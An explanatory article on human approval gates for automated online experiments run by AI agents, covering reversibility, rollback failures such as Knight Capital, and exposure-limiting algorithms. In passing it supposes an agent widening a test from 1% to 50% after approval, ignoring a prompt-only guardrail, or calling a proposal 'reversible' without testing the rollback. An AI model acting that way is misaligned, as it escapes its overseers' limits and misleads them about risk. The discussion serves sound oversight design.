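# Deciding which automated experiments need human approval

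## What does an approval gate for automated experiments decide?

At an approval gate, the system decides whether an automated experiment may start, must wait for a person's approval or may not run. An online experiment tests a change to a website, an app or the software behind it. A company tries the change on stored records or on some of its users, measures the result and decides whether to keep it. In an automated experiment, software proposes, starts, monitors or ends the test with little human work. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can plan a task, write code and operate other programs.

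Suppose an online grocer runs such an agent, and it proposes two experiments. The first would change the learning rate of the model that ranks products in search results (the learning rate sets the size of each correction during training). The agent would train a copy of the model on last month's logs and check how well the copy predicts what shoppers bought. If the idea is poor, the grocer loses some computing time. The second experiment would charge half of all shoppers $5.49 for a box of cereal and the rest $4.99 for two weeks, to learn whether sales hold up. Some shoppers would pay fifty cents more than others even if the idea turned out to be good.

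Both proposals have real counterparts. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that try out learning rates on logged data. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, let retailers test prices on its shoppers to learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers filled identical baskets at the same moment and took screenshots. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, with the highest up to 23% above the lowest, and basket totals differed by about 7% on average. The analysis is based on 193 usable submissions from 437 participants, who were not a representative sample and did not complete their purchases. This weakens the averages, but not the finding that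 one shop had two prices for the same box of corn flakes. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025 and maintained that they had involved few retailers and no personal data.

If every experiment needed human approval, engineers would spend much of their time approving settings such as learning rates. With no approval requirement, the cereal price would reach shoppers before anyone at the grocer had read the proposal.

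### The basic vocabulary

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current version or a changed one and compares the outcomes. Because only chance determines who sees which version, a difference too large for chance to explain is evidence that the change caused it. An even split gives the most precise comparison, because the variance is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the share of users who get the change (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018, in *SQR*, an account of practice at LinkedIn). This is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 21 at q = 0.05, so a test on 5% of users needs roughly five times the traffic for the same precision. The most precise test therefore exposes half of all users, which conflicts with the more cautious choice of exposing fewer.

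A bandit replaces the fixed split between options with one that changes as results arrive. A simple version sends nine visitors in ten to whichever option has done best so far and the tenth to an option picked at random. Fewer people end up with the worse option, but only as judged by the chosen measure. A bandit that maximises revenue will steer shoppers towards the higher price for as long as they keep paying it. No one fixes in advance how many people will see each option, so whoever approves a bandit without a cap has approved exposing nearly everyone to whichever option it favours.

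A feature flag is a switch that selects between old and new code while the program runs. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team that rewrites an algorithm in a town-planning game and keeps the new code switched off behind a flag. The team turns it on for its own staff, then for a random 1% of players, then for everyone, and the product manager later uses the same mechanism for an A/B test. Each step requires only a change of settings, so anyone, or any agent, with permission to edit the settings can start an experiment, and a gate that inspects only new code will miss it.

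The 1% step in that story is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. In its worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles, so releasing it to 5% of traffic makes only 1% of all requests fail. The chapter calls the procedure effectively an A/B test, but the aim is to catch gross failures early, and the preferred measures in its example are error codes and response times. The cereal price would pass such a check because the page loads quickly and the till works.

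Guardrail metrics cover some of what a canary misses. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit during an experiment, such as cancelled orders in a test meant to raise revenue. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends computing the same core set of measures, including guardrails, for every experiment in a product. When a guardrail metric worsens past its limit, the usual response is rollback, which returns software or settings to their earlier state. *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, describes this as simply rerouting users to the old version. For the grocer, rollback restores the old price but does not refund customers who already paid the test price.

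### From idea to launch

The learning-rate proposal is the better one to follow through its whole life, because it starts on stored data and need not stay there. A gate could sit at any of these steps:

1. The agent proposes the new rate and writes the change. A gate here controls which parts of the system the agent may edit.
2. It trains a copy of the model on logs and scores the result. The open questions are whether the agent may read those logs and how much computing time it may use.
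3. It sets up a live test, with a hypothesis, measures, guardrails, a share of users and an end date. No shopper has seen anything yet, which makes this the natural place for the main gate.
4. The new model goes to staff, then to 1% of shoppers, then to more. Each increase can have its own check.
5. Half of all shoppers get the new model for at least a week, the minimum that LinkedIn advises, so that the results cover weekday and weekend habits.
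6. Someone, or something, makes the launch decision: whether to give the change to everyone. The grocer may still keep a small group on the old version for a month or more, to see whether the effect lasts.

One such change at YouTube replaced the rule that adjusts the model during training and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005. It was tested first on logs and then on live traffic, where Wang and colleagues report a gain of 0.06% on a site-wide metric, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. The same small code change could not affect any viewer at step 2 but could alter what a great many people saw at step 4. Each step therefore needs its own permission, so an agent allowed to test learning rates offline still needs approval to try the best one on users.

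### Starting, continuing and launching

People often speak of "approving an experiment" as if it were one act, when the six steps contain three separate decisions.

The decision to start an experiment exposes the first user to it. At LinkedIn, site reliability engineers (the staff who keep the service running) and other stakeholders review the setup, risk level and initial plan before an automated rollout begins. Once they approve it, the setup can't be changed. This matters much more when an agent runs the experiment, because without that restriction a person could approve a test on 1% of shoppers and the agent could raise it to 50% an hour later.

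The decision to continue comes up repeatedly while the test runs. When Xu and colleagues wrote, LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and took about four increases in exposure to bring one to all users. That meant roughly 20,000 decisions a year, and the company built an algorithm to make them. The algorithm estimates the risk of showing a change to a share q of users as |δ| × r × q, where δ is the relative change in a metric among the people affected and r is the share of traffic that the change can affect. If a change cuts orders by 2% and can affect every shopper, showing it to 5% of them reduces total orders by about 0.1%. The algorithm uses minimum values for r and q so that a very damaging change doesn't count as safe merely because few people encounter it. Exposure may increase if the estimated risk is below a tolerance set by the metric's owners.

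LinkedIn set its algorithm to favour speed. It accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a test whose risk was above the tolerance, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, reasoning that it could spot bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the algorithm recommends expanding. In a replay of 484 past experiments, it would have halted 29% before they reached half of users. Xu and colleagues think these tests were probably meant to move the metrics, so a halt is a reason for someone to review a test but doesn't prove that the test is harmful.

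The launch decision is whether the change is good enough to keep. The criteria can be strict. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) requires, among other things, that every guardrail metric be shown to stay within its limit, that no tracked metric be significantly worse, and that no check on the experiment's quality fail. Companies that automate much of the earlier work tend to leave this decision to a person. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an agent for recommendation systems, but engineers choose what enters an A/B test, and people decide on full release in a separate Launch Review.

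The terms "experiment" and "launch" overlap in use. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* counts any new code that makes an externally visible change as a launch, so a test on 1% of users may already be one. The confusion matters when the test itself does the harm. If a grocer requires a signature only for the final launch, nobody has to approve the cereal experiment, and shoppers pay the higher price during the test even if the launch review later rejects the idea.

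### What the gate can answer, and who can approve

A gate needs more answers than yes and no. Five are enough for most purposes:

| Outcome | What happens | Example at the grocer |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The experiment starts and leaves a record | A new learning rate, on stored data |
| Run and notify | It starts, and a named person gets a message and can stop it | A smaller image format for 1% of visitors |
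| Run within limits | It starts, and separate software enforces caps on users, time and losses | A new order of search results for 5% of shoppers, for one week |
| Wait for approval | Nothing starts until a named person agrees | The cereal price |
| Refuse | Nothing starts, and no ordinary approver can overrule the gate | Prices based on a shopper's medicine purchases |

An experiment that requires only notification can run without a reply, while one that requires approval cannot, so if the person is on holiday, the image test runs and the price test does not. Running within limits depends on automatic controls that work without anyone watching, and O'Reilly's *Best Practices* describes the two usual ones. An automatic kill returns users to the safe version when a measure crosses its threshold, and an automatic step extends the experiment to the next share of users as long as the guardrail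 measures stay within their limits.

Requiring approval from "a person" is also too vague, because different people can catch different faults. A colleague with the same training can check the setup. At Microsoft News, a configuration error once removed the search box from a page for both groups in a test. Comparing the two groups didn't reveal the fault, since both had lost the box, and Microsoft found it only by comparing them with users outside the experiment. A second engineer reading the configuration might have caught it earlier. The product's owner can better judge how large a loss of sales or goodwill a test is worth, but also has the most to gain from running it.

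Privacy and legal staff consider matters that the other reviewers have no reason to notice. New York requires online retailers to disclose when they use consumers' information to set prices. Some store pages on Instacart carried the required notice, with an added line about randomized tests, while the company insisted that the tests used no personal data. *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that in January 2026, after the tests had ended, the state's attorney general said the notices may not have been clear enough and demanded to know how the company had chosen customers for the tests. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, included Instacart in a study of pricing at nine companies. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) points out that this is not a finding of wrongdoing.

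An ethics board, like those universities use for research on people, can ask whether it is acceptable to run a test on people who do not know about it. Instacart mentioned shoppers' lack of awareness matter-of-factly in marketing to retailers, which Groundwork Collaborative quotes: "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." An engineer could confirm that every setting of such a test is correct without considering whether it is acceptable to run it on people who do not know.

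### What AI agents change

Until recently, someone had to think of each change, code it and set up the test, which limited how many proposals reached a gate. Agents now do most of that work. With agents, YouTube went from between one and ten experiments a week to about a hundred, by the company's rough count. If a careful review takes half an hour, ten experiments take a reviewer five hours a week and a hundred take fifty, which is more than a working week. The number of reviewers doesn't grow as fast, so either the queue grows until the agent's speed is worthless, or the reviews get shorter until they catch little.

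The proposals also become harder to predict. Older tuning software searched within ranges set by engineers, so a person could inspect the ranges once and then let the software run. The YouTube agents write new code and can redefine the reward, which is the score the ranking model learns to maximise. A reviewer who has read ninety learning-rate changes may not be ready for a proposal that changes what the system counts as success.

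The company also cannot rely on the agent's own instructions to sort proposals. In the prompt that Wang and colleagues print for the agent that manages live tests, the guardrail is a written instruction to keep a certain metric from rising more than 1%. A language model may nearly always follow such an instruction, but only software outside the model can block the experiment when it does not. The gate therefore has to be separate software that sorts proposals before anyone reads them, using a rule that people have written in advance. Where many proposals are alike, a person can approve a whole range of them once, with limits on size and duration, which leaves more time to review proposals such as the cereal price change.

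## When can an experiment really be undone?

The obvious criterion for such a rule is whether the company can undo the experiment. If it can, a mistake does little harm and the agent may as well go ahead; otherwise, someone should review the experiment first. Turning off a feature flag reverses a software change within minutes, but it doesn't refund shoppers who already paid the higher cereal price. Many engineers would still treat the flag as enough to show that the experiment can be undone.

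Rollback restores the original setting, but undoing the experiment's effects means returning people to the position they would have been in without the test. An agent can often tell from the code alone whether it can restore a setting, but it can't tell from the code alone whether anyone can undo the effects, because that depends on what people paid, read, learned or decided during the test.

### What a rollback leaves behind

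Financial loss is usually the easiest harm to repair. The grocer knows who paid the test price and can refund fifty cents to each card. But some cards will have expired, and if shoppers have to apply for the refund, many won't bother for fifty cents. A refund also doesn't help shoppers who saw the $5.49 price and went without cereal.

Messages are harder to undo. The grocer can delete an unread notice inside its own app, but it cannot take back an email that someone has read. A shopper who reads that an order was cancelled may buy dinner elsewhere within the hour. If the grocer sends a correction, some recipients will never open it.

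Disclosed data may be impossible to recover, because its publisher has no control over copies that outsiders make. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines by picking a chat and ticking a box. The company soon withdrew the option, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). OpenAI then had to get the conversations out of search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 of them, some with highly personal content. More than 100,000 chats had already been saved in the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages, according to Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed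 From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), though a marketing agency's blog post is weak evidence for the exact number.

Data can also persist inside a model. If the grocer's agent trains a ranking model on records that it should not have read, deleting the records does not change the model. The reliable remedy is to discard the model and retrain from an earlier version that was not trained on them, which is possible only if the company kept one. Live tests create a milder form of this problem. Shoppers' clicks during a test enter the logs, and next month's model trains on them even if the grocer has already ended the test.

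Ending an experiment also may not reverse the decisions other people made in response to it. A supplier that sees cereal sales fall may cut its next delivery, a rival may match the higher price, and a shopper may cancel a membership. The test results may not show how suppliers and rivals reacted at all, because an A/B test compares shoppers with other shoppers. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) notes the same limitation at Google, where experiments that randomise users are poorly suited to measuring how advertisers and publishers respond.

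### Users who keep reacting after the test ends

Habits are the one kind of lasting effect that companies have measured with some care. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which measures unrelated to the change moved strongly. Many of these effects disappeared when the team repeated the test on more people. They had occurred because Bing sorted users into fixed groups, called buckets, and reused the same buckets from one experiment to the next, so people could enter a new test while still reacting to an old one. Experimenters call this a carryover effect.

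The team already knew that carryover existed but not how long it could last. In one case it gave both groups of users the same version for 7 days to check that they behaved alike. It then ran the A/B test for 47 days, switched it off and watched the same users for more than three weeks. It measured sessions per user, or how often people came back to Bing. The gap between the groups outlasted the test and seemed to disappear in about the third week afterward. In another case a bug had given users a really bad experience, and three months later their groups had still not fully returned to the earlier level. These cases show that users can behave differently for months after a company fully restores the old version, but two cases that surprised the team can't show how common such effects are.

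Bing's remedy was to reshuffle users before each new experiment. The system can then compare the new groups on data from the last few days, before either had seen the change, and reshuffle if they already differ. Reshuffling protects the next comparison by spreading users affected by earlier experiments evenly over both groups, but it does not reverse the effects on those users. It matters more when an agent runs a hundred tests a week, because without it the agent may attribute the after-effects of an old idea to its newest one.

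Hohnhold and colleagues at Google studied how people learn to ignore ads. They call a fall in users' inclination to click on ads "ads blindness" and a rise "sightedness". A long A/B test alone can't isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of the change is much larger and varies with the seasons and other updates. So after the test they gave both groups the same version. Any difference that remained during this "post-period" came from what the groups had experienced earlier.

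The drawback is that this method gives an answer only when the test is over, often after months. To track learning during the test, the team added another group, which it drew anew each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old version. This group saw the new version for that day only. Comparing it with people who had seen the new version all along also isolates the effect of past exposure, since both groups see the same thing that day.

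For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. The change in habit after t days is about L(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where L is the eventual change and τ sets the pace. If τ were 60 days, an illustrative value, 11% of the eventual change would have happened after a week and 78% after 90 days. A time limit on an experiment therefore limits how far users adapt to a change as well as how many of them encounter it.

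Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the learning to ad quality. People who have seen or clicked on poor ads become less willing to click on later ones. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. The researchers worked in Google's search-ads group, but their conclusion went against the simple commercial case for showing more ads, and they tested it with negative controls and by checking that larger doses had larger effects. At LinkedIn, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time under different ad loads. A two-week test of extra ads could look profitable and pass every guardrail, yet leave its users less willing to click after the extra ads had been removed.

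### The unrecoverable share

Since effects can persist for weeks, for months or for good, a yes-or-no label such as "reversible" loses most of the information that a gate needs. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far someone could actively reverse them. For an experiment, this degree can be written as a fraction, the unrecoverable share:

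u = harm that remains after all repair ÷ harm if nobody repaired anything

Repair includes rollback, refunds, deletion and anything else the company does to undo the harm. The share of harm that remains is 0 if repair removes all of it and 1 if repair removes none.

Suppose 10,000 shoppers each buy one box at the higher price and together overpay by $5,000. If automatic refunds reach 96% of them, $200 remains unrefunded and u is 4%. If shoppers have to apply and only 30% do, $3,500 remains and u is 70%. The test and its flag are the same in both cases, so u differs only because of how the grocer pays refunds.

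Most experiments have several effects, and the overall share should weight each effect by its size. Suppose the price test also leads 50 people to cancel their memberships, at a loss of $100 each, and none of them returns. Total harm is now $10,000, and $5,200 of it remains even with automatic refunds, so u is 52%. If the proposal had mentioned only the refunds, the estimate would have been 4%.

The evidence for an estimate differs by kind of effect:

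| Effect | How to estimate the share | What to assume without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | The share of past refunds that failed or that nobody claimed | 1, until a refund process exists |
| Messages | The share of recipients who opened past messages before staff could have withdrawn them | 1 for email and texts |
| Disclosed data | Whether any outsider could have made a copy; access logs give only a minimum | 1 |
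| Data in a trained model | Whether the company has a clean earlier model and can retrain from it | 1, unless the model never left the test |
| Habits | The gap between groups in a post-period, divided by the gap at the end of the test | The figure from the most similar past test, or 1 if there is none |
| Other people's decisions | Interviews with those affected, and contract terms on cancelling or reversing | 1 |

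The share given for habits needs a date. In the first Bing case it would have been near zero after a month, while in the bug case it was still above zero after three months. The temporary loss should be counted separately, because a habit that eventually fades still does harm in the meantime. For every row, the estimate should come from records or from someone other than the agent proposing the test.

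*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) raises the objection, in the context of environmental law, that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. In an experiment, a shopper who waits an extra second for a page never gets that second back, so u, the unrecoverable share, is strictly 1, even though the harm is too small to need human review. The unrecoverable share alone therefore can't determine whether a person should review an experiment. The gate must first multiply it by the size of the harm to get the residual harm.

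### Why reversibility deserves weight

The economic case for caution about irreversible acts comes from work on wilderness preservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that could be developed or preserved. Preserving the land now leaves both choices open later, but developing it does not. If people will learn more about the land's value, keeping both choices open has a value that a calculation based on today's expected values leaves out.

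Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let D be the later benefit of development and P the later benefit of preservation, both uncertain today. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the better option. The right-hand term is the result for someone who picks now, on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a person who has learned the truth can always make the choice they would have made without it. Nor does the result depend on a dislike of risk, so it holds even for a company that cares only about its average profit.

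The same calculation works for an experiment. Suppose that a change gains 20 with probability 0.7 and loses 30 with probability 0.3, in whatever units the company uses. There are three ways to handle it:

- Start now, with no way back. The expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5.
- Wait for a review that costs 2 and reveals the truth. The company goes ahead only if the change is good, so the expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12.
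- Start now, with a rollback and repairs that hold the total loss from a bad outcome to 3. The expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 3 = 13.1.

In Fisher's terms, the value of keeping the choice open is 14 − 5 = 9, which is the most the company should pay for a perfect review. If the company can undo the bad outcome cheaply, losing 3 instead of 30, a review saves only 0.9 on average and still costs 2. In that case, 10% of the loss is unrecoverable. If the unrecoverable share is u, starting now is worth 14 − 9u, which equals the 12 from waiting when u is about 22%. In this example, an experiment should start at once if its unrecoverable share is below that level and wait if it is above.

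If a reviewer catches a fraction k of the bad changes and never rejects a good one, the review saves 9uk on average and is worth having if that exceeds its cost of 2. When none of the harm is recoverable, a reviewer who catches a quarter of the bad changes saves slightly more than the review's cost. When half of the harm is recoverable, the reviewer has to catch at least 44% of them.

Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something from it. If a proposal sits in a queue for three days and someone then clicks "approve" without reading it, nobody has learned anything from the delay. For many experiments, running the test is the only way to learn the answer. A reviewer can't tell from reading a proposal whether shoppers prefer a new order of search results. Human review is best used for questions a reviewer can answer beforehand, such as whether the price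 test is legal, whether refunds would work and whether the setup is wrong.

Delay can also cause harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where postponing costly controls avoids one irreversible commitment but lets warming continue. The grocer would face a small version of this if its agent proposed to fix a fault that charges some customers twice, since more people would need refunds each day the fix waited for approval.

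In a letter to shareholders, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Amazon's founder distinguished "one-way doors", decisions that are consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, from "two-way doors", decisions that can be reversed. He wanted slow deliberation only for one-way doors. Business Insider quotes his warning that large organisations tend to apply the same deliberation to both, which makes them slow and leads them to experiment too little. The European Union's AI Act also makes reversibility a condition for some real-world tests of AI systems.

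Bezos offers a management rule without data, but the arithmetic supports it when u is close to 0 or 1. His image of one-way and two-way doors is less helpful for working out who can go back. The cereal price is a two-way door for the grocer, which can change it any afternoon, but not for a shopper who never gets the refund. A later Amazon shareholder letter describes two-way decisions as having "few (if any) ramifications" once reversed. That is a stricter test than being able to revert, and OpenAI's checkbox would have failed it.

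### When the rollback itself fails

The value of 13.1 assumes that the rollback works. If it works with probability r, and the company otherwise suffers the full loss of 30, starting now is worth 5 + 8.1r. That exceeds the 12 from waiting only if r is above 86%. A company that has never tried its rollback has little basis for assuming r is that high, and a failed attempt can also increase the loss.

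Knight Capital, an American brokerage, learned this on 1 August 2012. It was deploying new code permanently, not running an experiment to compare groups, but it relied on a flag, a staged release and the removal of new code, which are also the usual ways to start and stop experiments. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

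Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and it never retested the function. On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one, and the firm had no rule requiring a second person to check.

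When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were already complete. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

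As the losses mounted, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made matters worse. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they too began to send orders without end. Rolling back the code did not restore the conditions under which the old code had been safe. The release had given a previously harmless flag a new use, and the rollback did not remove that flag from incoming orders.

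No rollback could have restored the market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Some other traders got worse or better prices than they would have otherwise. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight's case supports the objection that any gate favouring reversible experiments may rely on rollbacks nobody has tested. An agent can write "reversible" in a proposal without testing the rollback, and a reviewer who sees a feature flag may believe it.

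The best reply is to rehearse the rollback before launch. On a separate copy of the system, staff or an agent record how it behaves, turn the change on and send sample orders through it. They turn it off while some orders are still in progress and compare the outputs, stored data and settings with the record. They also practise the repairs, such as refunding a test account, and time the whole procedure. A rehearsal at Knight that sent a flagged order to a server with only the old code would probably have exposed the fault. In the numerical example, if a rehearsal raises r from 80% to 98%, the value of starting at once rises from about 11.5 to 12.9. Starting at once is then worth more than waiting for the review, provided the rehearsal itself reduces that value by less than about 0.9. An agent can do much of this work, but approval should require the record of the rehearsal, not just the agent's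 report that it succeeded.

A later change can invalidate a successful rehearsal. Power Peg had once stopped when it should, but years later a change elsewhere in the program broke that function. The company should repeat the rehearsal whenever it changes anything the rollback depends on. It also needs a way to stop the activity without relying on the old version. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever code was on the servers.

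Rehearsals can also cause harm. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery with made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. So the copy used for a rehearsal must have no connection to live customers or markets, and someone has to check afterwards that no test data remains in use. Even a careful rehearsal tests only software and procedures. It can confirm that a refund reaches a test account within an hour, but only data from earlier experiments can indicate whether shoppers who felt cheated will come back.

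## How much harm can an experiment do before it is stopped?

A working rollback helps only from the moment someone uses it. Until then, people keep meeting the changed version, so the gate needs an estimate of how much harm will build up in the meantime and how much of it will last. That quantity is the residual harm:

residual harm = n × h × u

Here n is the number of people exposed, h is the average harm per person before any repair, and u is the share of that harm that can't be repaired. In the cereal example, total harm was $10,000 across 10,000 shoppers, so h is $1.00. u is 52%, so the residual harm is $5,200.

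The grocer can get n for that test from the plan, because the higher price costs shoppers money for as long as the test runs. Many other experiments do harm only through a fault that nobody expected. For these, n depends on how long the test takes to reveal the fault.

### Detection time

Suppose the agent redesigns the checkout page, and the new page confuses some shoppers. On the old page 5% of visitors buy something. On the new one 4.75% do, a fall of one twentieth. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Purchases also vary by chance, so the grocer can't see the difference until enough people have used both pages. With two groups of equal size, each group needs about

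16σ² ÷ Δ²

people, where σ² is the variance of the outcome from one person to the next and Δ is the difference to be detected. The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters usually accept a false alarm in 5% of tests where nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. These choices give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 here, and Δ is 0.0025. The new page therefore needs about 121,600 users.

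The share of traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so if the grocer shows the new page to 1% of visitors and compares them with another 1%, it still has to expose 121,600 people. The experiment just takes longer. A larger comparison group reduces the number somewhat. If 5% of visitors get the new page and the other 95% serve as the comparison, about 64,000 people have to use it. No split brings the number below 60,800.

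If the confusion costs these shoppers an average of $0.20 each in wasted time and abandoned orders, the gross harm by the time the test has enough data is 121,600 × $0.20 = $24,320. With an unrecoverable share of 0.1, the residual harm is $2,432. That is less than half the residual harm from the cereal price test, even though the checkout test reaches twelve times as many people.

The table repeats the calculation for faults of other sizes. It assumes 40,000 new visitors a day, equal groups and a loss per person proportional to the size of the fault. The formula is only approximate for the largest falls.

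| Fall in purchases | Users who must meet the fault | Time if 1% get the new page | Time if half get it | Gross harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1,216 | 3 days | 1.5 hours | $2,432 |
| One quarter | 4,864 | 12 days | 6 hours | $4,864 |
| One tenth | 30,400 | 76 days | 1.5 days | $12,160 |
| One twentieth | 121,600 | 304 days | 6 days | $24,320 |
| One hundredth | 3,040,000 | 21 years | 152 days | $121,600 |

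A smaller fault does more total harm before the test detects it. A fault one tenth as severe harms each person a tenth as much but takes a hundred times as many people to detect, so the total is ten times as large. In practice the test would usually end before detecting the fault. Testing the new checkout on 1% of shoppers for two weeks would expose 5,600 people and cost them $1,120, and the grocer would probably see nothing wrong. If it then launched the page to everyone, the same fault would cost shoppers $8,000 a day.

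A canary release limits the harm from gross failures but does little to limit the harm from subtle ones. Even after the data reveal a fault, people need time to respond. Suppose the alarm sounds at night and nobody acts on it for 12 hours. In that time, another 10,000 people encounter the fault if half of visitors get the new page, but only 200 do if a canary release shows it to 1%. Counting the people exposed before the alarm, the canary cuts total exposure from about 11,200 people to 1,400 for a fault that halves purchases. For a fault that reduces purchases by 5%, it cuts exposure from 131,600 to 121,800, or by about 7%, and detection takes most of a year.

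The assumption of new visitors every day is generous, because regular customers return and add less information than new ones. At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues found that for almost all metrics the benefit of running longer "drastically diminishes after 1 week". They asked colleagues which was more likely to give a significant result, 5% of traffic for two weeks or 10% for one. Most chose the longer test, but the larger one was more precise. They also describe a change that reduces revenue by 1%, which a two-day test on 50% of traffic can detect but a two-week test on 10% can't. The longer test also loses more revenue (1.4% of a day's total, compared with 1%), even though it seems more cautious.

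Even a very large service can be short of data. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2016) attributes this to the many outcomes whose standard deviation is large relative to their mean (a high coefficient of variation). Purchases are one example, because most visitors buy nothing. If only 0.5% of the grocer's visitors bought something, detecting a fall of one twentieth in that rate would take almost 1.3 million treated users. Many changes also affect few people. At LinkedIn, 60% of experiments reached fewer than a tenth of active users.

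Before the test starts, the number from the formula is a reasonable middle estimate, and the whole planned exposure is the bad case, because a test with 80% power misses one in five faults of the stated size at the planned sample size. If no metric tracks the harm, the company will never detect it, however many people take part. In the cereal test, revenue would rise, and the grocer would learn of the harm to shoppers only if someone had decided to measure it.

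### Two ways to set exposure

A company can also let early results determine how many people see the change next. LinkedIn's algorithm does this by comparing the estimated risk with a daily tolerance for each metric. If the grocer tolerated losing 0.5% of purchases, a checkout page that cut purchases by 5% could be shown to at most 10% of visitors.

The permitted steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and the algorithm picks the largest one that the evidence supports. It uses a sequential test, which allows daily checks of the data without increasing the risk of error. It also accounts for prior expectations, so a server change that should not affect users is presumed safe at the start. Some of the more than one hundred metrics will look bad by chance, so the algorithm corrects for the number of metrics before it declares a breach. It expands a test only if at least 80% of the metrics look safe.

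In the replay of 484 past experiments, the algorithm would have let 58% move past the 5% step after one day, and a full week of data supported all of those decisions. Experiments that reached half of users would have taken a median of 12 days, about half as long as they actually took. The replay is good evidence that the algorithm is fast and consistent, but weaker evidence that it protects users, because the team simulated the smaller steps from data collected at 50% and used the company's own metrics.

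The formula uses the absolute size of the change in a metric, so a large rise counts as a risk just as a large fall does. Xu and colleagues explain that they had seen many apparently positive movements turn out to be bad. A jump in revenue from a higher cereal price could therefore hold the test back, but only if it exceeded the tolerance.

The daily tolerance has no memory, however. A test that costs the grocer 0.5% of purchases every day for two weeks loses 7% of a day's purchases, and on each of those days the algorithm would consider the loss acceptable. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that gives the whole release one budget. They call it a batched bandit because it changes the share of treated users between stages, not after every visitor. The company sets a budget L and a tolerance a, and the algorithm aims to ensure that

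P(total loss < L) ≥ 1 − a

With a set to 5%, at most one release in twenty may exhaust its budget. The total loss is the difference between how treated users fared and how they would have fared on the old version, added up over all of them. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group.

The algorithm then divides the tolerated chance of exhausting the budget among the stages. With ten equal stages, each may carry a 0.51% chance, which leaves about a 95% chance of staying within budget across all ten (0.9949^10 ≈ 0.95). Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimates of the average result in both groups and the uncertainty of those estimates. It uses them to predict the spread of possible losses for any number of treated users. It then chooses the largest number, up to half of the people arriving, that keeps the chance of exhausting the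 budget within the stage's limit. Early on, uncertainty alone keeps this number small. Good results allow faster expansion, and if no number is safe enough, nobody gets the change.

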